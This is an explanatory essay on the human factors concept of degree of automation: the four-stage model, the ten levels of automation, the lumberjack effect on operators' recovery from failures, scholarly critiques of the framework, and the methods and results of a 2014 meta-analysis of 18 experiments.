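# Degree of autonomy across the four stages of action, from selecting information to carrying out the action

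## The four stages and the people who supervise them

Degree of automation is a measure from human factors research, the field that studies how people work with machines. It ranks automated systems by how much of a task they take over from a person. One system may only gather information, while another may also interpret it, choose an action and carry it out. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed the measure to study a trade-off that engineers had long suspected. As a machine takes over more of a task, the work goes better while the machine functions properly, but the operator, the person who supervises it, becomes less able to notice a failure and step in. The operator may be a physician, a pilot, an air traffic controller or a driver. Designers often rely on the operator to handle these failures, so leaving the operator less prepared weakens that safeguard.

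The first stage is information acquisition. Suppose sensors track a hospital patient's heart rate, blood pressure and temperature. Automation at this stage can flag the abnormal readings. Without it, a nurse or physician has to scan many numbers and pick out the few that matter, which psychologists call selective attention. Because the machine takes over this task, writers also describe the stage as selecting or filtering information.

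A more ambitious system combines the abnormal readings into a diagnosis. This is information analysis, which would otherwise require the physician to hold several findings in mind at once and draw an inference from them. If the system also recommends a treatment, it performs decision and action selection, where the physician would otherwise weigh the alternatives and choose one. In the last stage, action implementation, an automated infusion pump can deliver the drug, which would otherwise be done by hand.

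When a system goes from giving a diagnosis to recommending a treatment, the physician's job changes, even though a physician who knows the diagnosis often knows the treatment too. Working out a treatment from a diagnosis requires some understanding of the patient's condition, but a physician can accept a recommended treatment without doing that reasoning.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out these four stages as the places where a machine can take over. The stages follow a simple model of how people process information. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an engineering reference, matches information acquisition to human sensory processing, information analysis to perception and working memory, decision and action selection to decision making, and action implementation to response selection.

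### Ten levels of choosing and acting

Within a single stage, a machine can do anything from a little of the work to all of it. Researchers call its share the level of automation, and the best-known scale of levels comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and no robot could yet handle one-of-a-kind jobs alone, so the practical course was to put a modest computer in the vehicle and leave a person in charge of it, which engineers call supervisory control.

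A system from the same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is an example. The operator placed a mechanical arm on a nut and started a stored program. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met resistance, the arm let go, returned and turned the nut again. Once the nut came free, the arm put it in a box and the computer handed control back to the operator. The computer controlled the arm for those few minutes, but the operator could interrupt at any moment by moving the control stick or pressing a stop button.

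Such an arrangement does not fit an all-or-nothing account of automation. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a person working unaided to a computer working alone. The table paraphrases the version in the US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998).

| Level | Division of work between operator and computer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator decides and acts without help |
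| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the operator approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts and always informs the operator afterwards |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the operator only on request |
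| 9 | The computer acts and determines for itself whether to inform the operator |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the operator |

Some steps between levels change the operator's role more than others. From level 2 to level 4, the operator still makes the choice and only the amount of advice changes. From level 5 to level 6, the effect of not responding reverses. If another patient calls a nurse away before she confirms a dose, a level 5 infusion pump delivers nothing, while a level 6 pump goes ahead with the dose. From level 7 upwards, the operator has no say before the action, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards.

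The scale has other versions. PetroWiki's has eight levels, and the top one covers every degree of autonomy beyond a computer that acts and then informs the operator. A statement that a system "is at level 8" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the version.

A larger limitation is that every row of the scale concerns choosing an action, carrying it out or reporting on it, and none concerns how the computer finds or interprets information. A hospital ward with elaborate alarms and automated diagnosis would be at level 1 as long as physicians chose and gave every treatment unaided. The National Research Council accordingly judged that the scale best fits decision and action selection. Parasuraman and colleagues used it the same way in 2000. MITRE, a US research organisation, gives the title of their table of levels as "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection".

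The National Research Council presented its levels as qualitative and relative, and cautioned that it did not intend them as an ordinal scale, on which each step reliably counts as more than the one below it. Researchers who rank systems by degree of automation therefore rely on an ordering that the council did not claim.

### From one scale to four stages

The idea of separate stages developed in the council's work on air traffic control, which Wickens and Parasuraman helped to edit. Controllers watch many aircraft on a screen, foresee conflicts and instruct pilots. A tool that highlights two converging aircraft and a tool that proposes a new course help with different parts of that job, and one scale could not describe both. The council therefore used three scales: one for information, one for decision and action selection, and one for action implementation.

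The information scale covered six operations on raw data: filtering it, sending different items to different users, transforming it, attaching an estimate of confidence, checking sensors against one another, and responding to users' requests for information. A system that did all six to a high standard had the highest level of information automation. Filtering also varied in degree. A display could highlight the relevant aircraft and grey out the rest, which the controller could still look at, or it could remove the rest from the screen.

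Action implementation had only two values, manual or automated. A controller who accepts a suggested clearance (an instruction or permission for a pilot) can speak it over the radio or send it over a data link with a single input. The council noted that this choice exists only at the lower levels of the decision scale. At higher levels, the computer carries out the action itself.

The council also recommended limiting decision automation to lower levels for tasks with more uncertain and risky consequences. Handing an aircraft over to another controller has predictable results, so a machine may safely make that decision. The results of a clearance are less predictable, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly.

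Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, observed that designers had traditionally assigned each task either to the human or to the machine. They explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, so that they would have less trouble than if they had to resume a task they had not been involved in.

In 2000 Sheridan, who had helped write the ten-level scale, joined Parasuraman and Wickens in writing the paper that combined stages with levels. They divided the council's information scale into information acquisition, which includes filtering, and information analysis, which includes computing the time until two aircraft meet from their positions, headings and speeds. That computation counts as analysis because no sensor reports its result. They also gave each of the four stages its own continuum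 from fully manual to fully automatic, so action implementation no longer had to be at one extreme or the other.

The meaning of a high level of automation therefore depends on the stage. *Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) describes the levels for judges. At a low level of information acquisition, a computer gathers and displays case material and offers to filter it. At an intermediate level it also highlights what is relevant, and at a high level it prioritises the material that the judge sees. At the full level it gathers and sorts everything and displays nothing, so the judge would have nothing to read even if humans still carried out every later stage. The distinction between stages also matters to people outside the profession. Most of the 296 people whom Barysė and Sarel surveyed in Lithuania rated each stage separately, and on the whole they favoured more automation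 in gathering information than in the later stages.

Barysė and Sarel's scheme also shows that the boundary between deciding and acting is less firm than the four-stage model makes it seem. They put the operator's limited time to veto under implementation, whereas the ten-level scale puts it under decision and action selection. Both placements are defensible, since a veto stops an action by overruling a choice, but two researchers could therefore describe the same machine differently.

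### Systems as profiles

Each stage has its own level of autonomy, so a system's description lists the level for every stage. This list is called its stage profile. A system may diagnose a patient automatically and leave the physician to choose and give the treatment, in which case its profile is high for information acquisition and analysis and zero for the other two stages. In another system, the physician can examine the patient, reach a diagnosis unaided and enter it into a computer, which then selects the treatment. An ordinary infusion pump automates only the last stage, delivering the drug after the physician has done everything leading up to the prescription.

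The stages are only partly independent. A machine that selects a treatment needs a diagnosis, and must produce its own if no physician enters one. Barysė and Sarel make the same point about judges, who must identify and analyse an argument before they can select it. The systems that researchers usually study automate the earlier stages along with the later one. This complicates the evidence, because an experiment that compares a diagnostic aid with a treatment aid often compares help at two stages with help at three.

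Wickens and colleagues reduce such profiles to a single ranking, which they call degree of automation (DOA). It rises when a system automates later stages, more stages, or a stage at a higher level. Autonomy is a related but separate idea that refers to what a system does without human involvement. An alarm that sorts a patient's readings without help is autonomous in that one job, but its degree of automation is low because the physician still diagnoses, chooses and treats. Official definitions of automation differ on how much independence they require. The National Research Council counts any device that partially or fully takes over a human function as automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design chapter *Automation* (2003) refers to the "independent accomplishment" of a function that a human used to carry out, which fits an infusion pump better than a list of suggestions.

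Kaber doubted the framework's practical use to designers. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could address some of these doubts.

### Measuring the operator

Automation puts operators in what the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described as a growing class of workers with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". To learn how people fare in such jobs, researchers measure both the work and the state of the person doing it.

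Routine performance is how well the operator and machine do together while the automation works properly. In a diagnostic task, an experimenter might record the share of correct diagnoses that physicians reach with a working aid. Return-to-manual performance is how well the operator does the task by hand after the automation has broken down. To measure it, the experimenter switches the aid off without warning after a long period of reliable operation and records the same share again. An aid can improve routine performance while worsening return-to-manual performance, and using the same measure for both makes this trade-off visible.

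Workload is the mental demand a task places on the operator. On the usual questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, operators rate a task on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Researchers can also add a second task, such as responding to a light. Poor performance on it suggests that the first task leaves little attention to spare. More automation should lower workload almost by definition, but a machine that is awkward to set up or monitor can add work.

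Situation awareness is the operator's perception and understanding of the current state and ability to predict what comes next. One way to measure it is to pause a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens and ask the operator questions. A physician might have to say what the patient's blood pressure is, why it has changed and where it is heading. Low workload does not guarantee good situation awareness. When a machine takes over a task, the operator can turn to other work, but then knows less about that task.

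Complacency means checking the automation less often than its actual reliability warrants. Experimenters can measure it by logging how often an operator opens the raw data behind a diagnosis and comparing that count with the number of checks needed for proper verification. A missed failure alone does not prove complacency, because if an aid errs once in ten thousand cases, an operator who checks it as often as warranted may still miss that error.

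Some failures are also easier to notice than others. When a pump stops and sounds an alarm, the nurse knows to take over, and return-to-manual performance measures how well the nurse then does the task. A wrong diagnosis looks the same on the screen as a right one, so researchers count errors of commission, in which the operator follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the automation raised no alert. Some researchers reasonably treat these errors as indirect signs of poor situation awareness, so a reported loss of situation awareness is sometimes inferred from the operator's mistakes, without a separate test of what the operator knew.

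## How the degree of automation is defined, and what it predicts

To rank stage profiles, researchers need a rule for when one system counts as more automated than another. Wickens and his colleagues adopted three postulates for comparing systems that are otherwise alike. The first is that a higher level within a stage counts as more automation. The second is that automating a later stage counts as more automation than automating an earlier one. The third, which they concluded from the first two, is that a system with higher levels at more stages is more automated.

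### Four comparisons

Three levels of automation are enough to show how the postulates work. A stage scores 0 if the operator does it by hand, 1 if its level of automation is low and 2 if it is high. A stage profile is four of these numbers, one each for information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation, in that order. A hospital system that picks out the important readings and gives a single diagnosis, but leaves treatment to the physician, has the profile (2, 2, 0, 0).

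Wickens and his colleagues distinguished four kinds of comparison between two systems, A and B. The table illustrates each with an invented pair of hospital systems.

| Comparison | System A | System B | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure levels | (2, 1, 0, 0): lists several possible diagnoses | (2, 2, 0, 0): gives one diagnosis | B |
| Pure stages | (2, 2, 0, 0): gives one diagnosis | (2, 2, 2, 0): gives one diagnosis and recommends one treatment | B |
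| Aggregation | (1, 1, 0, 0): highlights readings and lists possible diagnoses | (2, 2, 2, 0): gives one diagnosis and recommends one treatment | B |
| Confound | (2, 2, 0, 0): gives one diagnosis | (1, 1, 1, 0): highlights readings, lists possible diagnoses and suggests several treatments | No ranking |

In the rows for levels, stages and aggregation, B matches or exceeds A at every stage, so anyone who accepts the postulates has to rank B higher. In the confound row, A does more of the analysis and B does some of the deciding, so their ranking depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. Those numbers only mark an order, and nobody has measured how much more work a high level takes over than a low one. If a high level is worth 2, A totals 4 and B totals 3. If it were worth 1.4, A would total 2.8 and B would still total 3, which would reverse the ranking. In the other three rows, B ranks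 higher whatever numbers are used, provided that high stays above low.

Ranking the confounded pair would require a common unit for two quite different steps, one from several possible diagnoses to a single diagnosis and the other from no treatment advice to some. Wickens and his colleagues had no confidence that anyone had found such a unit or ever could. The lack of a unit matters to a designer choosing between a very good diagnostic aid and a modest aid that also suggests treatments, but it did not affect their analysis, because none of the 18 experiments they pooled compared such a pair.

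With three levels and four stages there are 81 possible profiles, which make 3,240 pairs. A stage-by-stage comparison ranks 1,215 of those pairs, or 37.5 per cent. Many of the 81 profiles describe machines nobody would build, and a few are impossible, since a system that acts on its own choices without asking cannot leave implementation to the operator. The share of pairs that can be ranked may therefore be higher among real products. Even so, a designer will sometimes be unable to tell which of two systems has the higher DOA.

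The ranking in the pure-stages row seems hard to dispute partly because, in the table's example, B does everything that A does and then recommends a treatment. If A only diagnoses, (0, 2, 0, 0), and B only selects a treatment based on the physician's own diagnosis, (0, 0, 2, 0), each machine does a job that the other leaves to the physician. B still ranks higher under the postulate about later stages, but only by stipulation. A physician who finds the diagnosis hard and the treatment obvious could reasonably say that A has taken over more of her work.

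In the systems researchers usually study, automating a later stage also means automating one more stage, so the experiments offer little evidence about how much the lateness of a stage matters by itself.

The step from diagnosis to treatment may also matter because a diagnosis eventually turns out right or wrong, while a recommendation also depends on how bad an unnecessary operation is compared with an untreated illness. The machine's weights for these harms may differ from those of the physician or the patient, so a physician can accept the machine's diagnosis and still disagree with its recommendation about surgery. From the operator's point of view, a system that recommends treatments can be wrong in more ways than one that only diagnoses.

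### From less work to a worse recovery

The lumberjack effect predicts that as the degree of automation rises, performance will improve in routine use and worsen after the automation fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, summarized this for an audience at NASA with the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The height of the tree stands for routine performance, and the fall for what happens when the automation fails.

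Failure here includes a dead calculator battery or a bug in a program. Automation also fails in this sense when it meets conditions its designers did not plan for, or when it works as they intended but not as the operator expected.

The argument for the prediction starts with the claim that automation reduces workload. If a nurse used to read a patient's blood pressure every few minutes and adjust the rate of a drug, and an infusion system now does both, she has less to do.

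She can now attend to other patients, which is probably why the hospital bought the system. Nothing forces her to look away from it. If she spent the free minutes watching the pump, the rest of the argument would not go through. A model of visual attention that Wickens presented in the same talk gives some reason to expect that she will look less. It adds up four influences on whether an operator looks at a particular display:

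salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly the display attracts attention, effort is how hard it is to move the gaze to it, expectancy is how likely it is to show something new, and value is how much the information matters to the task. If a pump has worked for months, the nurse has little reason to expect its display to show anything new, so expectancy is low. If the pump is across the room, effort is high. Wickens concluded that operators rarely check an out-of-the-way display that seldom changes, even if they value what it shows.

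Because she looks less, she loses situation awareness. Operators can lose track of the process, the machine, or both. She may fail to notice that the patient's blood pressure has begun to fall. Or she may notice the fall without knowing that the pump has already doubled the dose in response, so she misjudges how ill the patient is.

When the pump stops working, a nurse in this position reacts late or makes the wrong correction. The first failure should be the worst, because she has no experience to make her expect it. Wickens added that the loss of manual skill can also cause poor recovery. A nurse who has not set a dose by hand for a year may understand the situation and still set the dose badly. A better display would not restore her skill, and a one-afternoon experiment could hardly detect its loss.

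Reliability alone can produce much of this chain, since people also stop checking a simple alarm that has never been wrong. The degree of automation (DOA) adds to the explanation only if a higher DOA makes recovery worse at the same reliability, so a fair experiment compares systems that fail equally often.

### Why choosing may keep the operator informed

Distraction explains why an operator might miss a failure, but it explains less well why an operator who has been watching the screen throughout might still not understand what is on it. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) each briefly describe part of the field, and Wickens's account draws on a finding from memory research. People remember an action better if they generated it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect.

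A physician who chooses an antibiotic herself has to consider the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs. If the decision aid goes down an hour later, she probably still remembers those facts because she used them. A colleague who accepted the aid's recommendation may have had the same facts on the screen without working through them. On this account, even a system that waits for approval gives limited protection, because approving an option takes different thinking from coming up with one.

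If distraction were the only cause, the failure response might worsen a little with each increase in DOA. If the generation effect also contributes, the sharpest drop should come where the machine begins to select actions, between a system that diagnoses and one that recommends a treatment. The pooled experiments suggest a drop at that boundary, though few of them provide evidence about it.

How the harm from a failure changes with DOA matters for design. If the harm stayed the same up to a fairly high DOA and only then began to rise, a designer could automate up to that point and gain nearly all of the routine benefit without making failures more harmful. If the harm rises from the very first step, each improvement in routine performance also makes failures more harmful.

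Wickens pointed out in 2021 that the two explanations suggest different repairs. If operators recover badly because they no longer generate actions, the designer has to give some of the choices back to them, which reduces the routine benefit of automation. If the cause is instead that they cannot see what the automation is doing, a clearer display might restore their awareness while the automation keeps doing the work. Wickens called this second possibility a "free lunch". The display would provide what engineers call transparency by presenting the raw data the machine is processing, or by explaining in text or graphics what it is doing and why.

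Wickens was cautious about the trade-off well before that talk. In the account Hancock and colleagues published, he described the model linking routine performance, failure performance, workload and situation awareness as "perhaps overly simplified". He recalled that he and others had reported in 2010 that a higher DOA did not necessarily produce a worse response to failure, and suggested that intuitive displays and training for unexpected events might explain this. The lumberjack effect is therefore best read as a tendency that good design can weaken. This reading makes the effect more believable but also harder to refute, because an experiment that doesn't find it may have used good displays.

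### Weighing routine savings against failures

A higher DOA can be the better choice even if the lumberjack effect is real. An office may as well automate its photocopier fully, because a failure would do little harm. Where failures are serious, a designer can compare the expected cost of each option, which is the routine cost plus the probability of a failure times the extra cost it would bring.

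Take some invented numbers. A low-DOA system costs 10 units each time someone uses it, mostly in the operator's time, and a failure adds 100. A high-DOA system costs 6 in routine use, but a failure adds 500 because the operator recovers badly. If *p* is the probability of a failure on any one use, the expected costs are:

- low DOA: 10 + 100*p*
- high DOA: 6 + 500*p*

The two systems cost the same when 400*p* = 4, which is a failure probability of 1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the low-DOA system costs 10.1 and the high-DOA system 6.5. At 5 per cent, the low-DOA system costs 15 and the high-DOA system 31.

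The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, which is hard to get when failures are rare. A designer who runs a system 300 times without a failure can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent, provided that the test conditions resemble real use. That is just about enough to justify the high-DOA system in this example, but real failures often come from conditions that nobody thought to test.

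Both systems also have the same failure rate, *p*, in the example, which favours the more complex one. If the high-DOA system failed twice as often because it has more parts and makes more judgements, the simpler system's break-even failure rate would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.44 per cent.

A failure may do more harm when failures are rare. At a failure probability of 0.5 per cent, the formulas give 10.5 for low DOA and 8.5 for high DOA. But operators who almost never see a failure are likely to be less ready for one. If their surprise raises the extra harm from 500 to 1,000, the figure for high DOA rises to 11, which is worse than the low-DOA system's 10.5. Making a system more reliable may therefore help less than the formulas suggest, although it would usually still help.

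Expected cost also doesn't account for who benefits and who is harmed. The hospital saves four units on every routine use, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a failure. Averaging also makes one disaster equal to many small delays with the same total, which a regulator or a family might not accept.

A designer can also try to reduce the extra loss from a failure in the high-DOA system. If a clearer display cut that loss from 500 to 200, the break-even probability would rise from 1 to 4 per cent. Wickens in effect hopes that transparency can achieve such reductions without worsening routine performance.

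### Loops, overlaps and mixed systems

The concept depends on dividing work into stages, and several researchers doubt that real work divides so neatly. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* printed a paper by David Kaber on frameworks of types and levels of automation, together with commentaries by other researchers. Some of these articles had appeared online in 2017. Much of the dispute about the concept appears in that issue, though parts of the dispute are older.

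The four stages may not suit the control of a changing system, because they suggest a line that starts with information and ends with an action. Richard Jagacinski, in his part of the article by Hancock and colleagues, described such control as a sequence of decisions in which each action sets the context for the next. For example, a dose of a drug changes the patient's blood pressure, and the new blood pressure is the information for the next dose. Researchers usually use control theory, the mathematics of such loops, to judge whether the whole sequence stays stable and reaches its goal efficiently, rather than whether each action is correct. An infusion system could choose a defensible dose every time and still fail by that standard, if each dose takes effect so late that the patient's blood pressure swings up and down.

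A defender of the four stages can answer that the stages are kinds of work, and that a loop repeats them. For example, an infusion system that measures, interprets, decides and delivers has the profile (2, 2, 2, 2) on every pass. This answer works well if the division of work stays the same from pass to pass.

A profile of automation levels across the four stages works less well when the division of work between human and machine changes. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises a commentary by Naikar, who objected that levels describe who does what and leave out who *can* do what. A nurse and a pump may both be able to adjust a dose, but the profile doesn't show that they can trade the job back and forth during an emergency. One could write a separate profile for each arrangement, but the list soon becomes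 long.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, reported the same problem in industrial plants. A plant combines protective devices, controllers, scripts and larger programs, and they found that assigning the mixture a single rank was speculative. Some airlines had similar trouble with autopilot functions that pilots switch on in different combinations. Jamieson and Skraaning considered using several hierarchies, one for each stage or function, but saw a danger that the description could come to fit each plant so closely that it no longer supported general predictions.

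Stage profiles already show a mild form of that problem. A single scale ranks any two systems that differ. Two stages with three levels each give 36 pairs of profiles, and a stage-by-stage comparison ranks 27 of them, or 75 per cent. With four such stages, the share falls to 37.5 per cent. Each added distinction makes the description of the machine more accurate but leaves a larger share of pairs unranked.

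### What a single order leaves out

Other critics object to dividing work between person and machine at all. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticised lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". *Modeling Human–System Interaction* reproduces such a list, which assigns inductive reasoning and judgement to people, and quick responses and great force to machines. A designer who follows it gives each task to the better performer, assuming that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the job.

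Dekker and Woods replied that the important effects of automation are qualitative. People change their skills and routines when they start working with a machine. A nurse with an automatic pump learns which of its alarms to take seriously, and plans her round so that she is nearby when the drug runs low. A count of the tasks that have moved from her to the pump would leave out this new work. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

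In the 2018 issue, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues turned a similar concern into a design method called co-active design. As Kaber described it, designers study how person and machine depend on each other and use that to decide what to automate. Two infusion systems with the same profile can differ in how the nurse and the machine depend on each other. One may let the nurse see the next planned dose and change it in advance, while the other only lets her switch the system off.

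The charge that the framework ignores such changes is partly unfair. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2000 paper that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The lumberjack prediction depends on that premise. If the pump took over part of the nurse's work and left the nurse otherwise unchanged, the nurse would recover from a failure equally well whatever the pump had been doing before.

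But degree of automation captures only one such change, the loss of readiness to take over. The two infusion systems would receive the same rank, although the nurse would probably recover better with the one that lets her see ahead. Wickens sensibly deals with this by treating transparency as a separate variable, and in doing so concedes the critics' practical point that designers need to know more than the degree of automation.

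### Faulty concepts or missing detail

Kaber accepted that experiments on levels of automation had produced inconsistent results, and he called for more detail. According to his later summary, designers need descriptions of how people respond to each level, including the consequences for performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. He used driving as his example. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that he wanted more human involvement at level 3 of the standard driving scale than the scale specified, particularly in navigation and in monitoring the road and the system.

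Jamieson and Skraaning thought that more detail would not help, because they suspected that the concepts themselves were faulty. They quoted Jordan, who in 1963 had blamed a dead end in allocating work to people and machines on concepts that "do not enable the discipline to order the facts properly". Their suspicion came from twenty years of simulator research on complex industrial processes, including a study of nuclear operators. Human factors models had predicted little in that research.

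Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that researchers could ever collect the data for a finer model. Price had warned in 1985 that such predictions would require large amounts of human performance data, calibrated to each new design, and that these data would probably never exist. Jamieson and Skraaning also cited the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones. If nobody can deduce how such a system will behave from its parts, rules from simple laboratory tasks will not carry over to it. They preferred to build prototypes, test them in realistic settings and extract design principles from the results.

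At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in 2014, the software architect Clinton Chapman said his technical section had been reviewing levels of automation over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found the concept useful for automating drilling, and nobody said yes. This is weak evidence against degree of automation. The section had been looking at the ten-level scale and at Endsley and Kaber's levels, and a list of levels can be useless for designing a drill even if the broader prediction about failures is true.

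Kaber argued for keeping the framework because it was useful and researchers had nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned how useful a model could be if it predicted poorly, especially where lives depend on the design. They also rejected the demand for a replacement, since a failed theory does not become acceptable because its critics have no alternative. They are right logically, but designers still have to decide how much to automate, and without the framework they will probably fall back on some cruder assumption about what operators can handle.

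It is harder to say whether the concepts are faulty, because poor predictions could also come from an omitted variable. If clear displays cancel the harm of a high DOA, as Wickens suggests, a study that mixes clear and confusing displays could find no overall effect even if his account was correct. But supporters cannot use this defence freely, because if they could add a new condition after every disappointing result, no result could count against their account. The version that includes transparency avoids this problem because it predicts in advance that, among systems with the same high DOA, operators with the clearer display should recover better from the first failure.

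Jamieson and Skraaning allowed that predictions from levels of automation might be valid for simple work that students can learn within hours. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because both sides could accept that the lumberjack effect exists in some laboratory tasks and still disagree about whether it is relevant to designing a power station.

### What remained for designers

In his reply to Kaber, Wickens proposed both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model, and his 2021 talk shows one way to combine the two. For simplicity he used two stages, assessing the situation and deciding what to do, and illustrated them with a collision-avoidance aid for pilots. The aid displays all nearby aircraft at a low level of assessment, and only the most threatening one at a high level. It offers a choice, such as climbing or turning left, at a low level of decision support,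 and tells the pilot to climb at a high level.

Using two stages leaves fewer boundaries to dispute and keeps the one where the generation effect should matter most, but it does not remove the confound. An aid that displays only the most threatening aircraft and offers no advice has a higher level at the earlier stage, but a lower level at the later one, than an aid that displays all the traffic and offers a choice of manoeuvres, so the two still cannot be ranked. The elaboration adds transparency. According to Kaber's summary of the 2018 issue, Wickens also saw a need to account for discontinuities in how people respond to rising levels, such as a sudden drop that a smooth trade-off curve would miss.

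Sheridan, whose ten levels had started much of the discussion, wrote that a science of allocating functions between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective" (quoted in EE World). He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers the criticism that the ten levels give designers no guidance by saying that they were never meant to in the original report. That is a fair defence of the 1978 scale, but it does not apply in the same way to degree of automation, because Wickens and his colleagues did draw advice for designers from their ordering.

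In his 2019 presentation, Kaber still included degree of automation at two points in a sequence of methods covering the life of a system, from the first idea to its disposal. During concept design, designers can use it to make a first division of work that takes account of possible failures and of operators who have lost touch with the task. During detailed design, they can use it again to find other divisions that would leave the operator better able to cope with a failure. He recommended other methods, including co-active design, for testing prototypes and for studying how people use the finished system.

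## The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

By the early 2010s, experiments on the lumberjack effect had produced mixed results. Some found the predicted trade-off, others did not, and a few favoured a medium degree of automation. Many were small, so those that found no effect may have had too few participants to detect one. A meta-analysis can partly overcome this problem by combining the results of many studies. Wickens and three colleagues published one in 2014, covering 18 experiments, and concluded that the results "fairly conclusively confirm" the lumberjack effect. That conclusion is fair for the benefit during routine operation, but there is much less evidence about what happens when the automation fails.

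### From experiments to ranks

The researchers searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked colleagues for hard-to-find technical reports. An experiment qualified if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure of performance. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a stricter rule, under which every experiment had to measure performance on the automated task as well as either performance after a failure or situation awareness. Only 11 of the 18 experiments have both kinds of result in the published table, so the researchers must have used the looser rule.

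Most meta-analyses average effect sizes, such as the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The original experiments rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by DOA, with 0 for work without automation, 1 for the least automated system, and higher ranks for more automated ones. One researcher assigned these ranks and two others checked them. The researchers then ranked the same conditions by outcome, from worst to best. Two conditions tied unless the experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them (p < 0.05).

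Suppose an experiment compares three hospital aids. The first gives a diagnosis, the second also recommends a treatment, and the third also delivers the drug. Their DOA ranks are 1, 2 and 3. Physicians treat significantly more patients correctly with the third aid than with either of the others, and results with the first two do not differ significantly. The outcome ranks are therefore 1.5, 1.5 and 3.

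To compare the two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. The version that allows for ties is:

tau = (C − D) / √(P × Q)

C is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. P is the number of pairs that differ in DOA, and Q is the number that differ in outcome. The three aids make three pairs. The third aid ranks above the other two in both rankings, so C is 2 and D is 0. All three pairs differ in DOA but only two differ in outcome, so P is 3 and Q is 2. The result is 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.816.

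A tau of 0.816 appears four times in the published table, twice positive and twice negative. It doesn't measure the size of the differences. The third aid could have raised the share of correct treatments from 80 to 82 per cent or from 80 to 99 per cent, and tau would be 0.816 in both cases if the difference was significant. A large difference in a small experiment might miss significance and count as a tie. Wickens and his colleagues acknowledged that this coarse coding might have led them to underestimate the trends.

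Experiments with few conditions also easily produce extreme values of tau. With only two conditions, tau can only be −1, +1, or 0 if they tie (strictly, tau is undefined for a tie). A single significant difference between two aids therefore counts as a perfect correlation.

Finally, the researchers averaged the taus for each measure, weighting every experiment equally regardless of its size. They then used a one-tailed t test to check whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

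### What the averages show

The table gives the average for each measure and the number of experiments it is based on. A negative tau for workload means that operators found the work less demanding as DOA rose, and one for situation awareness means that they had less of it.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Positive / about zero / negative | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 | 0.0005 |
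| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 1 / 3 / 5 | 0.031 |
| Second task, routine | 8 | +0.29 | 3 / 5 / 0 | 0.042 |
| Second task, after a failure | 3 | 0 | 0 / 3 / 0 | no test |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 2 / 4 / 6 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 / 4 / 5 | 0.049 |

The result for routine performance is the most secure. The effect is in the same direction in 12 of the 16 experiments, and an average this high would be very unlikely if DOA made no difference. However, part of that average may come from comparing automation with no automation. If three aids all improve on manual work by the same amount, three of the six pairs of conditions differ in outcome and tau is 3 / √(6 × 3), or 0.71. An experiment in which the *degree* of automation made no difference could therefore still raise the average.

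The average for return-to-manual performance comes from nine experiments, which are not fully independent. Mica Endsley or David Kaber was an author of four of them, and Bernd Lorenz and his colleagues contributed two more. Wickens and his colleagues also used a one-tailed test, which leaves out the possibility that a higher DOA helps operators recover. A two-tailed test doubles the p-value to about 0.06. Their choice was defensible because they had predicted the direction of the effect, but a designer would still want to know if it went the other way.

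A comparison within experiments is more persuasive. Wickens and his colleagues counted nine experiments that measured both routine and return-to-manual performance, and reported that DOA had a more positive correlation with routine performance in eight of them. The published table has both values for only eight experiments. Seven fit the pattern, and the eighth has zero for both. If each of the two values were equally likely to be the higher one, all seven would fit the pattern less than 1 per cent of the time.

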